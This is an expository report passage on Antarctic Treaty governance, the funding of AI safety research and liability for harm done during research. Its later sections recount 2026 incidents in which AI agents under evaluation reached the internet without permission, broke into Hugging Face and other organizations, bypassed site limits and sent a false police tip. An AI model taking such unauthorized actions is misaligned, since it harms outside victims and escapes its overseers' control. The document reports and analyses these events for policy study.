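In practice, consensus means that no voting country formally objects, so it gets harder to reach as the number of voters grows. Suppose each country has a 2 percent chance of objecting to a proposal, whatever the others do. The proposal then has a 78 percent chance of passing with the original twelve voters, but only 56 percent with 29. Real objections are not independent, since allies often object together, and diplomats can bargain before a meeting. Still, each new voter is another country that could object, which gives existing members a reason to hesitate over any newcomer, even one whose research is excellent.

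Antarctica's main scientific committee had assessed the emperor penguin as endangered because of shrinking sea ice, using criteria the parties had agreed to. According to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Host Country Communiqué* (2026), an overwhelming majority at the treaty meeting in Hiroshima wanted to give the species special protection. Jiji Press' *Antarctic Treaty Meeting in Hiroshima Fails to Reach Accord* (2026) reported that China and Russia opposed this. The parties therefore agreed only to keep monitoring the penguins and to use the powers they already had.

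The parties have also been slow to regulate tourism. Until the late 1990s, 6,000 to 7,000 tourists visited each year. About 120,000 went in the 2024–25 season, and the parties are still working on a common framework. A 2005 annex on liability for environmental emergencies is still not in force.

The parties have still adopted more than 500 measures and recommendations by consensus since the treaty began, and in Hiroshima they created two new protected areas and revised the plans for thirteen others. The consensus rule also helps keep powerful countries in the system, because nobody can outvote them on something they consider vital. Replacing the rule would be very difficult, because even if a conference of all the parties approved an amendment by majority, it would take effect only after every voting country had ratified it.

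### What inspections find

Remarkably, the Soviet Union agreed in 1959 to inspection anywhere at any time. Press and McGee credit this provision with preparing the way for later arms control treaties. Countries inspect less often than the wording might suggest. In 2020, 30 countries ran 76 stations, according to the Australian Antarctic Program's *Australia conducts treaty inspection of Antarctic stations*. Australia, one of the most active inspectors, has carried out 12 rounds of inspections since 1963, about one every five years.

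The *Report of the Intersessional Contact Group on Inspections in Antarctica* (Netherlands, Republic of Korea and United States, 2017) lists 20 countries that took part in at least one inspection between 1998 and 2015. Britain and the United States took part in five each, and most of the others in only one. Inspections need ships or aircraft, people with the right languages and technical skills, and good weather, so remote stations may go decades without one. In 2020, Australian observers made the first ground inspection of Russia's Molodezhnaya station since 1983.

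Those observers visited six sites that summer, four of which nobody had inspected before. The Australian Antarctic Program's *Australian Antarctic Treaty Inspections 2020* reports that they had full access everywhere and that everything they saw complied with the treaty. This is good evidence that the six sites had no missile launchers, but much weaker evidence that equipment with both scientific and military uses was not serving military purposes. For example, a satellite ground station may look the same whether it receives data for researchers or for an army.

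Inspectors do not have to announce their visits, but they usually do for safety reasons, which gives stations time to prepare. In January 2026, American officials arrived unannounced at Australian, Chinese, Indian and Russian stations. This was the 16th American inspection and the first since 2020, according to *The United States Staying the Course in Antarctica* (Muntean, 2026). Muntean, a former State Department adviser on Antarctica, took it as a sign that the United States still finds the treaty useful.

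An inspection report gives the opinion of the country that sent the observers, and its recommendations are not binding. Most governments that answered the 2017 survey wanted a way to follow up on them, such as asking the inspected country to report back after two or three years.

### How much countries share

There is less direct evidence about the duty to share data. Countries report their activities through a common electronic system, and the Hiroshima meeting passed a resolution urging governments to "redouble efforts" to use it, which suggests that some do not file complete reports. The Strategist's *Amid discord and disagreement, the Antarctic Treaty System is failing* (2026) describes the resolution as at best a restatement of existing duties. The International Hydrographic Organization, which coordinates the charting of the seas, says the meeting also kept the collection and sharing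 of sea-chart data among its priorities (IHO (2026)).

Scientists work together across borders. Papers in Gray and Hughes's sample averaged about five authors from 1.65 countries. But a joint paper may present a result without the underlying data, and these averages don't measure what governments withheld.

The diplomacy has been more secretive than the science, since journalists cannot attend the meetings. Walters (2026) reported in *Antarctica’s ‘Ice Curtain’ actually cracks as secretive Treaty meeting minutes released* that the parties published the minutes of the Hiroshima meeting in less than a month, possibly a record, after pressure from Australia, the Netherlands and South Korea.

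### The mining ban

The 1959 treaty did not mention mining. In 1988 the parties negotiated a convention that would have regulated it, but they abandoned the convention and banned mining. The *Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty* (1991), in force since 1998, makes Antarctica a natural reserve and prohibits all activity relating to mineral resources except scientific research.

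The mining ban has no expiry date. The year 2048, which people sometimes give as one, is when any voting country can first demand a conference to review the protocol. The conference could propose ending the ban by a majority that included three quarters of the countries that had a vote in 1991. Three quarters of the current voting countries, including all of the 1991 group, would then have to ratify the proposal. Even then, the ban would continue until binding rules on mining were in force. Leaving the protocol would be easier than changing it. If an amendment had not taken effect within three years, any party could withdraw by giving two years' notice.

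The exception for research is harder to police. A geologist who maps metal deposits may be studying the continent's history, preparing for a future mine, or both. Rabitz (2023), in *Mining Beyond National Jurisdiction*, thinks China, which has studied Antarctica in depth for decades, probably has a long-term interest in Antarctic resources. OSW's *Krill, space and the race for the seventh continent* (2026) suggests that China may turn to minerals after 2048, though its main economic interest there today is marine life such as krill.

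### Strains in the 2020s

For decades, diplomats prided themselves on keeping other conflicts out of Antarctic meetings, but this has become harder since 2022. The official report of the 2024 meeting gave "current political circumstances" as a reason for not agreeing on Belarus, which Ferrada calls the first open acknowledgement of its kind. In Hiroshima, Ukraine demanded the release of one of its scientists, whom it said Russia was holding on false charges. Russia rejected the accusation and asked the parties to report restrictions that could hamper work in Antarctica.

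The Strategist concludes that the system is failing, partly because the great powers propose less than they used to. Russia submitted three working papers in 2024 and one in 2026, while China went from one to none. These numbers are too small to prove much, and they can fluctuate from year to year. The United States submitted four papers in 2024, none in 2025 and four in 2026. The blocked applications are more worrying, because they make the treaty's offer of a vote in return for research less credible.

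### Is it fair to give votes for research?

Supporters of the system can point out that it rewards countries for producing something useful to everyone. Published results about ice and climate are a public good, while the vote is a club good that gives each country a private reason to contribute, like market access in the earlier example with ten actors. The system also means that the people making the rules have some experience of working in Antarctica.

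One objection is that Antarctic research is expensive. The US Congress provided $700 million for polar research and operations in the 2026 budget, including at least $118 million for Antarctic logistics. A small country needs far less, but the legal scholar Francis Auburn argued in 1982 that the expense of having to build a station might discourage countries from joining at all. Countries that cannot afford to take part may still suffer if melting Antarctic ice raises sea levels.

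The voting countries include some that are not rich, such as India, Peru and Ecuador. In 2021, all the voting countries together had 55 percent of the world's population, according to the Antarctican Society's *Membership growth in the Antarctic Treaty*. The figure overstates how inclusive the system is, because most of those people live in China and India, and well over a hundred countries have no vote.

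A second objection is that the system may reward building stations more than doing good science. The first latecomer to gain a vote, Poland in 1977, did so after building a station, and most later applicants followed its example. A station shows that a country can transport and house people, but not that its science is good. Gray and Hughes compared the number of papers each country published with the number of beds at its stations. The five most productive countries published between 8 and 142 times as many papers per bed as the five least productive. Stations also damage the environment, especially on the scarce ice-free ground where penguins and seals breed.

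### Sharing the cost

Some countries have found cheaper ways to take part. The Netherlands uses a laboratory at Britain's Rothera station, and Britain provides the logistics. It published more papers per bed than any other country in the study. France and Italy share Concordia station. Ukraine took over a British station in 1996 and gained its vote in 2004. A country like Kenya could follow the Dutch example by sending scientists to South Africa's station, if South Africa agreed.

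Sharing a station does not guarantee a country a vote. Romania shares one with Australia but still cannot vote. A guest country also depends on its host, much as a university team would depend on the organization that brought it into OpenAI. An international station would reduce that dependence, and Spain proposed one at the Hiroshima meeting.

Countries also share the costs of inspections and research. The United States and Russia jointly inspected an Indian and a Chinese station in 2012. Joint inspections let a country without its own ship or aircraft take part. The Australian Antarctic Program Partnership's *Southern Signals* (2026) describes RINGS, an international plan to survey the entire Antarctic coast and improve forecasts of sea-level rise. No country could easily do this alone.

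### The conditions behind each feature

The vote that countries earn by doing research is worth having only if the voting countries control who enters Antarctica. The continent has no roads or neighbouring towns, so almost everyone arrives by ship or aircraft from a country that can regulate the trip. Japan, for example, requires most operators to get confirmation from its environment minister before they go. Countries with convenient ports can make access harder even for a voting member. The Izvestia article *Сквозь лед и знамя* (Sevriuk and Petrov, 2026) reports that Russia now sends supplies through South Africa because of Western sanctions, and that the longer route adds time, cost and risk. An agreement among governments would control much less if private groups could reach the continent without any government's help.

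Free exchange of results and the mining ban both depend on Antarctica currently having little commercial value. Rabitz explains that its minerals are poorly known and that mining them would be profitable only if prices rose drastically. Countries therefore gave up little when they banned mining. Sharing is harder where a discovery might make money. Szpak (2025), in *Antarctic Security and Adequacy of Legal Regulations*, finds the rules unclear on bioprospecting, the search for commercially useful substances in living things.

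Inspection works when observers can see the forbidden activity and tell it apart from what the treaty allows. A station stays in one place, and a military base or a mine would be hard to hide from a visitor. But an observer who examines a drill or an antenna may see exactly what it does without learning who will use the results or for what purpose.

Countries can leave their territorial claims unresolved because scientists can study the ice without knowing who owns it, but a mining company would need to know who could grant it a licence and collect royalties. The agreement to set claims aside therefore depends partly on the mining ban, and a valuable mineral discovery could make both harder to maintain.

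Consensus works only if the parties can wait for a decision. Canada can try again when the parties meet in Incheon, South Korea, in May 2027, and will lose little in the meantime. The delay could do more harm to emperor penguins, because the sea ice they depend on is already declining.

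## Who must do and pay for safety research

The Antarctic Treaty rewards countries that do research but does not require them to do any. Responsibility for AI safety research, in the first of its two senses, would be a duty to do the research or pay for it. These duties can fall to different parties. For example, a developer might have to test its own model while a chip maker pays a university to improve the tests.

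### Four grounds for a duty

A party may have a duty to do or pay for safety research because it created the risk, profits from the risky activity, is able to help, or agreed to. Climate ethicists call the first three grounds the polluter-pays, beneficiary-pays and ability-to-pay principles.

| Ground | US developer | Chinese open-weight developer | State that only uses AI | Chip maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
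| Created the risk | Strong | Strong | Weak | Indirect |
| Profits from it | Strong | Weaker, as it gives its weights away | Some benefit from use | Strong |
| Able to help | Strong | Strong, if it has enough chips | Little money, some useful skills | Strong |
| Agreed to | Voluntary promises | Voluntary promises | Broad declarations | Voluntary promises |

The first ground is the most demanding because money alone cannot satisfy it. A developer whose model might help someone make a pathogen should find out whether it can, even if a charity is funding similar research elsewhere.

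An open-weight model that is months behind the best closed ones can still add danger, because its safeguards are easier to remove and its developer can't cut off a dangerous user or recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. The lag is therefore a weak reason to ask less of the developer. A better reason is that open weights contribute to safety research, since outsiders need them to study a model's internals. That might justify the developer paying less, but it doesn't excuse the developer from testing the model before release.

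The chip maker's share of responsibility for the risk is harder to judge. A steel company is not responsible for every knife made from its steel, but unlike a maker of advanced AI chips, it doesn't know who the users will be. The chip maker has a few very large customers and knows roughly what they are building. But the developers decide how to train their models and when to release them, so the duty to test is mainly theirs.

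Profit is a better reason to charge the chip maker, which earns money whichever developer wins. It is a less exact guide to what developers should pay, since a developer that runs at a loss may still make its owners rich if its share price rises. A state that uses AI benefits too, but its hospitals and companies already pay for the AI they use.

Someone who is able to help can have a duty to do so even if they are not at fault, as when a swimmer passes a drowning child. But if ability were the only basis for the duty, a developer that hired excellent safety researchers would, oddly, owe more than a careless competitor that hired none.

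If duty depends on ability, that suggests a country like Kenya should contribute work more than money. The Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, which offers about $10 million in grants, lists roles that countries other than the United States and China could fill by providing independent evaluators, talent and neutral parties to verify agreements. Kenya could also test models in Swahili for much less than a Californian company would have to spend to do it well.

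An agreement can be the clearest ground for a duty to do or fund safety research, if it specifies how much. In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling superintelligent AI. Less than a year later it broke up the team responsible, and Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received the promised share. Most promises are too vague for a breach to be this clear. DeepSeek and 16 other Chinese companies signed industry safety commitments in December 2024, and Kenya signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in 2023, but neither text specifies an amount. Relying on agreements alone would also favour whoever promised least.

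Nvidia made a more definite promise in October 2026, when it pledged $250 million over five years for AI safety research in Britain. The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety* (2026) describes the pledge as support for academic laboratories that study the safety of AI agents. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026) notes that it consists of computing capacity from British cloud companies. Laboratories therefore cannot use it to pay researchers, and it also brings new users to Nvidia's chips. Even so, Nvidia previously had only general reasons to help, and now it has committed to deliver a specific amount by a set date.

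### The climate convention and the ozone fund

States have divided the cost of a shared danger before. The 1992 climate convention says they should act according to their "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities". This combines the first and third grounds. Every country has some duties, such as reporting its emissions, but rich countries have more because they had emitted most of the greenhouse gases and could best afford to help.

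The convention lists the countries that must pay, which were essentially the 1992 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. They must give developing countries "new and additional" money for reporting and for the agreed extra cost of climate measures, but the convention doesn't set each country's share. In 2009 the rich countries set a joint goal of $100 billion a year by 2020. By the OECD's count, they reached only $83 billion that year and passed the goal two years late.

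Even those figures are disputed. The OECD counts loans at face value, although the borrower has to repay them. Oxfam put the real value of the 2020 support at no more than $24.5 billion. The list of payers is also out of date, since it leaves out South Korea, Singapore and the Gulf oil states. In 2024 governments agreed on a new goal of at least $300 billion a year by 2035, again without setting individual shares.

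The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which controls chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, has a much more exact arrangement. Its parties created the Multilateral Fund in 1990:

- **Who pays:** Developed countries. Developing countries that used little of the chemicals per person pay nothing, and they had about ten extra years to phase the chemicals out.
- **By what scale:** The United Nations' scale of assessments, which divides the UN budget mainly by national income.
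- **For what:** "Agreed incremental costs". If a refrigerator factory has to switch chemicals, the fund pays for the new equipment and other extra costs of the switch, but not for the factory.
- **Who decides:** A committee of seven developed and seven developing countries. If they cannot reach consensus, a proposal needs two thirds of the votes and a majority in each group.

Donors agreed on up to $240 million for the first three years and $965 million for 2024 to 2026. Developing countries ended nearly all their use of CFCs, the best-known of these chemicals, by the 2010 deadline. Scientists writing for the UN in 2022 expected the ozone layer to return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world, and by about 2066 over Antarctica. The fund does not account for all of this progress, because the protocol also restricted trade with countries that did not join. The fund also did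 not prevent all cheating. In 2018 scientists reported unexpected new emissions of one CFC, and others later traced much of the increase to eastern China, although the fund had paid China to stop producing that chemical.

Most observers consider the ozone fund more successful than climate finance. Donors know what they owe, and applicants know what the fund will pay for. Both groups control the committee, so neither can easily accuse the other of running the fund for its own benefit. But ozone was also an easier problem. A few companies made most of the chemicals, they soon had substitutes to sell, and the work cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year instead of hundreds of billions. Replacing coal and oil would have been expensive even with a better scale of contributions.

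### What the world spends now

Nobody knows how much the world spends on AI safety research, mainly because no accounting rule makes developers report it separately. OpenAI says it invests "heavily" in safety and alignment (making AI systems act as people intend). Even a company that wanted to publish a figure would have to decide how to count work that is only partly about safety, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback.

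For fiscal 2026, Congress gave the Center for AI Standards and Innovation up to $10 million, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A bill would authorize $20 million a year from 2027, but Congress would still have to vote separately to provide the money. The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, called $20 million "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the center needed. The center's parent agency received $55 million for AI research and measurement, including the center's $10 million, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026).

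HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for Britain's AI Security Institute, possibly spread over several years. It also announced a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, with up to £200 million in credits from OpenAI and Anthropic for using their models. The credits probably cost the companies much less than their face value. The laboratory's work is also not necessarily research into making AI safe, so adding its budget to total spending on safety research would be misleading.

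The best list of foundations is the *AI safety funder bulletin*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. Its entries total roughly $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion expected for 2026. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, accounts for $400 million of the 2025 total and $1 billion of the 2026 total.

The bulletin acknowledges that these numbers are rough. It counts some money twice, when one funder gives to another, and leaves out grants that Coefficient Giving does not publish. The estimate of $350 million for Longview Philanthropy comes from doubling its growth in the first half of 2026. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is a guess based on its plan to give away $1 billion across all causes. Its AI programme includes cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people, so some of the money will not go to safety research. Funding probably did grow from 2025 to 2026, but the estimate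 of how much is unreliable.

Much of this money also depends on the success of the companies under study. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the next wave of philanthropic money depends on AI companies listing their shares. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that helped investigate the Hugging Face hack, is funded by a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. If AI shares fell sharply, developers might cut their safety teams just as foundations had less to give to outside researchers.

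### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project is the best example so far of a pooled fund. Britain's AI Security Institute launched it in 2025. It now has 16 backers, none of them Chinese or African. They include public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia, as well as OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and several charities.

The fund awarded more than £27 million to about 60 projects in eight countries, an average of around £450,000 each. Some recipients also get computing power and advice from the institute's researchers. OpenAI gave £5.6 million ($7.5 million), about a fifth of the total. Each backer decides how much to give because the fund has no set scale of contributions.

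In *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* (February 2026), the UK government promised a second round of grants that summer. The UK AI Security Institute now says on its *The Alignment Project* page that applications are closed and a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

In October 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists announced an AI Safety Fund of just over $10 million.

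Scientists had asked for much more. In May 2024 Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues proposed in the journal Science that large technology companies and public funders spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. That September, the version of the Venice statement that Gardels printed set a target of a third for its proposed global funds. The funds would also pay for ways to verify developers' claims without exposing their secrets.

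The pooled funds that followed were far smaller. At Anthropic's estimated computing spend of $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, the Alignment Project's £27 million would last about eight hours. Much of Anthropic's spending goes on serving customers, but if half were for research, a third of that half would be about $1.7 billion, close to what the bulletin expects all its foundations combined to give in all of 2026.

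### Dividing $600 million a year

Suppose governments agree to a global fund of $600 million a year for AI safety research. To keep the numbers simple, only four parties pay for it: a US developer, a US chip maker, a Chinese open-weight developer and Kenya.

The companies' figures are invented. The US developer earns $50 billion a year from AI, the Chinese developer $10 billion and the chip maker $240 billion. The US developer does 75 percent of the training, measured in computing power, the Chinese developer 20 percent, and the chip maker, which trains a few models of its own, 5 percent. The UN scale, which applies only to states, currently assigns 22 percent of the UN budget to the United States, about 20 percent to China and about 0.04 percent to Kenya, so the three states would divide the $600 million in those proportions.

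| Party | By revenue | By training compute | By UN scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| US developer | $100 million | $450 million | Whatever Washington charges it |
| US chip maker | $480 million | $30 million | Whatever Washington charges it |
| *United States, total* | *$580 million* | *$480 million* | *$314 million* |
| Chinese developer | $20 million | $120 million | Whatever Beijing charges it |
| *China, total* | *$20 million* | *$120 million* | *$285.4 million* |
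| Kenya | $0 | $0 | $0.6 million |

The United States and China want different rules. The United States pays least under the UN scale, while China pays least by revenue because its developer gives its weights away. The two American companies also disagree, because the chip maker would save $450 million if the fund charged for training instead of revenue. Kenya pays nothing under the first two rules, but it might prefer to pay $0.6 million if that came with a vote on how to spend the rest.

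Which countries have to pay can matter more than the scale that sets their shares. The ozone fund treats China as a developing country. If the new fund copied the ozone fund's list of developing countries along with the UN scale, China and Kenya would owe nothing and the United States would owe the full $600 million.

A revenue charge fits the second ground, profit, and would be based on accounts that auditors already check. Companies could still reduce the charge by selling AI in a larger software package and assigning most of the price to the other software, or by booking sales through foreign subsidiaries. The chip maker might raise its prices to recover some of its $480 million charge, in which case developers would end up paying that part.

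Charging for training compute fits the first ground more closely, since larger training runs tend to produce more capable and more dangerous models. It is also the easiest rule to evade. A developer could call part of a training run "testing", rent computers in a country that does not report to the fund, or train a small model on the answers of a larger one that somebody else had paid to build. Unless the fund made an exception, a developer would also owe more for retraining a model to remove a dangerous ability.

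Governments have few ways to manipulate the UN scale, because it is based on several years of national income. But they can pay late, or relabel existing domestic spending as a contribution to the fund. The scale fits the third ground, ability, but it makes taxpayers pay for a risk that companies created, unless the government recovers the money from those companies.

Payment in kind creates a problem under all three rules. If the US developer owed $100 million and paid in model credits that cost it 40 cents per dollar of list price, it would spend only $40 million. The fund would therefore have to value credits at cost. It would also have to limit how much of a bill credits could cover, or it might have plenty of access to models but no money for salaries.

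Revenue is probably the most practical starting point for setting payments, because a fund could check it soon and the companies that profit most would pay most. Fees based on revenue would undercharge a developer that trained dangerous models and gave them away, so the fund might need a minimum payment for very large training runs.

### When everyone shares the duty

When companies, governments, foundations and users share responsibility for safety research, each can leave it to the others, so the work can easily go undone. Blomquist and colleagues share this worry and want the leading developers and states to stay accountable, but that does not determine how much anyone should pay.

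A scale of contributions makes it clear who has failed to pay, because it assigns each contributor a specific amount. If a chip maker owes $480 million by March 31, for example, a missed payment is obvious, but nobody in particular is in default if the rule is only that "humanity should fund safety research." The ozone fund records what each country has pledged and paid, which shows which donors have fallen behind.

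The fund also needs a rule for defaults. If the US developer refuses to pay its $100 million, either the fund shrinks to $500 million or everyone else pays 20 percent more. The philosopher Liam Murphy has argued that nobody has to do more than what would be their fair share if everyone complied. That seems reasonable for a general research fund, but less convincing when the missing money would have paid to investigate a danger that threatens everyone. In that case, a reserve built up in earlier years would be fairer than a sudden bill for those who had already paid.

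The shared fund should not cover every duty. A developer that has paid its share still has to test its own models. Otherwise, companies could cheaply hand over work that only they have the access to do properly.

International institutions have not gone this far. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2025) calls for a UN-centred system with clear responsibilities, but the UN report it cites on paying for AI capacity-building considers only voluntary options. The Alignment Project also depends on voluntary funding. When its second round did not appear on schedule, outsiders could not tell which of the 16 backers, if any, had contributed less than expected.

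## Who answers for harm done during research

A developer that pays its full share into a research fund can still damage someone else's property while doing the research. The second sense of responsibility is the duty to answer for such harm, usually by paying for it. Lawyers use three main standards to decide who has that duty, and each would divide the Kenyan team's bill differently.

### Fault, strict liability and due diligence

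Under fault liability, a party pays for damage caused by its failure to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, it pays for damage its activity caused, however careful it was. Due diligence is a duty to take reasonable measures to prevent harm. Lawyers mostly apply it to those who supervise others, such as a state that licenses companies, and a supervisor can breach it even if no accident follows.

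Suppose the shop that received the Kenyan team's false orders is in Tanzania and lost $40,000 while its site was down. An engineer could have caught the team's mistake in half a day for $300. Without that check, a study like this has a 2 percent chance of such an accident.

The American judge Learned Hand proposed a test of reasonable care in a 1947 case about a runaway barge. Under this test, leaving out a precaution is negligent if its cost, *B*, is less than the probability of the accident, *P*, times the loss, *L*. Here *B* is $300 and *PL* is $800, so the team was negligent. The university would normally pay, because most legal systems hold employers liable for what their staff do at work. If the developer had also carelessly failed to monitor its own servers, a court might assign it 30 percent of the loss.

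| Standard | Team | University | Developer | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | Liable, but its employer usually pays | $28,000 | $12,000 | Nothing, unless its own officials were careless |
| Strict, for whoever designed the test | Liable, but its employer usually pays | $40,000 | Nothing | Nothing |
| Strict, for whoever operated the model | Nothing | Nothing | $40,000 | Nothing |
| Due diligence of the state | Depends on national law | Depends on national law | Depends on national law | Up to $40,000 if poor rules or supervision led to the accident |

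If the check had cost $2,000, skipping it would have been reasonable. Under fault liability, the shop's owner would have borne the full loss, while strict liability would still have made someone else pay. A rule that made the developer pay would be easiest to enforce, since the developer has the most money and controls the servers, but it would also give developers another reason to turn outside researchers away.

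Strict liability makes a sensible team no more careful than a negligence rule does, because a team that pays for every accident still wouldn't spend $2,000 to avoid an expected loss of $800. The economist Steven Shavell pointed out in 1980 that the two rules differ in how much of an activity people undertake. Under strict liability, each study costs the team another $800 on average, which discourages pointless studies and also some useful ones.

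### Tests that caused harm in 2026

The public first heard of the year's most serious research accident from its victim, Hugging Face. *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which the company published on July 16, described an intrusion by autonomous AI agents, but the company did not know whose they were. Its staff worked around the clock to rebuild machines and replace credentials. The company brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the attack to the police. Safety filters on commercial models blocked its attempts to analyse the attack, so it used an open-weight model instead.

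Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. They had been taking an internal test of hacking ability, with safeguards reduced, and had gone to Hugging Face to look for the answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems by July 11, but that no alert led OpenAI to investigate until July 19.

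One OpenAI team saw agents using the internet without permission in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not understand how serious this was, and testing resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes the company conceding that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. This concession matters under a fault standard because it is hard to call an accident unforeseeable after a warning.

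The incident also affected OpenAI, which locked away the main model involved, delayed training runs and spent more on monitoring. OpenAI helped Hugging Face investigate and gave the company access to models for its defence, but the July announcement did not mention paying for the damage.

The disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. On July 30, it reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations, in one case reaching a database with several hundred rows of real data. The earliest break-in was in April. The tests used an environment built by Irregular, an outside testing company, and a misunderstanding between the two companies had left it connected to the internet. Anthropic began the review on July 23, stopped all its hacking tests that day, and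 notified Irregular and the three organizations on July 27. The two organizations it managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

Anthropic said it was approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone". That is a sensible attitude for an engineer, but in a claim for damages a court would still want to know which company should have checked the connection. SecurityWeek reported in September that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth case and given METR broad access to transcripts and staff for an investigation lasting at least eight weeks.

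On August 4 OpenAI (2026) disclosed two more incidents at outside testers. One tester, Irregular, had told OpenAI on July 29 that a model had broken into a real website that happened to have the same name as the test's fictional target. The other was Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which had allowed internet access to make its tests realistic. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) said that agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. AISI found 19 instances in 122 attempts, according to the technical report quoted by Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI. Two involved an OpenAI model, and the rest involved another lab's models. AISI knew of no real harm. It contained the activity about an hour after detecting it on July 28 but did not tell OpenAI until August 3.

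The last group of cases involved ordinary websites. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, describes Claude submitting a sensitive form, running commands on a server and accessing data that required a token or a fee. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, briefed the White House and notified each agency. It did not name the organizations, partly at their request. Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company had also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

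One victim, the Philadelphia police, did speak publicly. On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a police website while practising tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of the tip from Anthropic in October and found that the website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it.

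| Test | Known harm | Who told whom |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal hacking test | Break-in at Hugging Face, some private data taken | Hugging Face told the public on July 16; OpenAI told Hugging Face on July 21 |
| Anthropic's tests with Irregular | Break-ins at three organizations | Anthropic notified them from July 27, up to three months afterwards |
| Irregular's test of OpenAI models | Break-in at one website | Irregular told OpenAI on July 29 |
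| AISI's hacking test | None known | AISI told OpenAI on August 3 |
| Claude's web tasks | False police tip, among others | Anthropic told the police on October 7, 81 days later |

Hugging Face is a technology company with its own security team. A small business might never have noticed the intrusion, let alone traced it to a test in California. People cannot claim compensation for harm they do not know about, so any liability rule for AI research probably needs a deadline for telling victims.

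### The lawsuit against OpenAI

*OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a public interest law group, sued OpenAI in a California court on September 29. The group cites a state law, in effect since January, that bars defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously.

This law removes an excuse but does not create strict liability, since a claimant still has to prove that the defendant did something unlawful. LASST alleges that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the break-in knowingly or through wilful blindness, which could be harder to prove than carelessness. The warnings in May could help LASST prove knowledge, but knowing that agents had reached the internet is different from knowing that they would attack another company.

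Hugging Face has not sued. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST therefore had to claim an injury of its own, the dozens of hours its staff spent briefing people about the incident. LASST is seeking a court order against further break-ins but no damages, so even a complete victory would not compensate Hugging Face. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

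### Europe's research exemption

The European Commission may also act on the same events under the AI Act. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to its AI Office, which found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, relying on Euronews, 2026, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*). The requests cover security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

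Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, reported on December 4 that formal investigations could open that month or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The legal dispute is over whether the Act's research exemption, in Article 2(8), covers accidents in internal tests. The exemption excludes "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a planned trial of a system outside the laboratory. An agent that gets out of a laboratory by accident doesn't fit that definition well.

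The opposing argument starts from Article 55, which requires companies that already sell powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks that may stem from a model's development as well as its sale or use. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

That argument seems stronger for some models than for others. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had begun releasing in June, also took part. If the exemption ends when a model goes on sale, the Commission would have a better case over GPT-5.6 Sol than over the prototype, even though the prototype was more dangerous.

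A fine would go to public funds and would not compensate Hugging Face for its losses. The EU's new product liability directive, which member states must apply from December 9, 2026, will not help much either. It makes software companies liable for defective products even if nobody proves they were at fault, but only individuals can claim, and only for products that a company has put on the market or into service.

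### How states answer for private activity in space

Governments faced a similar problem when spaceflight was new and could hurt people in distant countries. Space Studies Institute's *SPS International Agreements* recounts that the UN General Assembly agreed in 1963 that states should answer for damage from the objects they launch, and on the same day asked for a draft convention on liability. The convention took nine more years to complete.

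Article VI of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty makes each state internationally responsible for its "national activities" in space, including those of private companies, which the state must authorize and continually supervise. On the traditional reading, the state answers for a company's conduct as if it were the state's own. An article on the international law site Völkerrechtsblog sets out a narrower reading, under which a state answers only for activities that the general rules of international law attribute to it.

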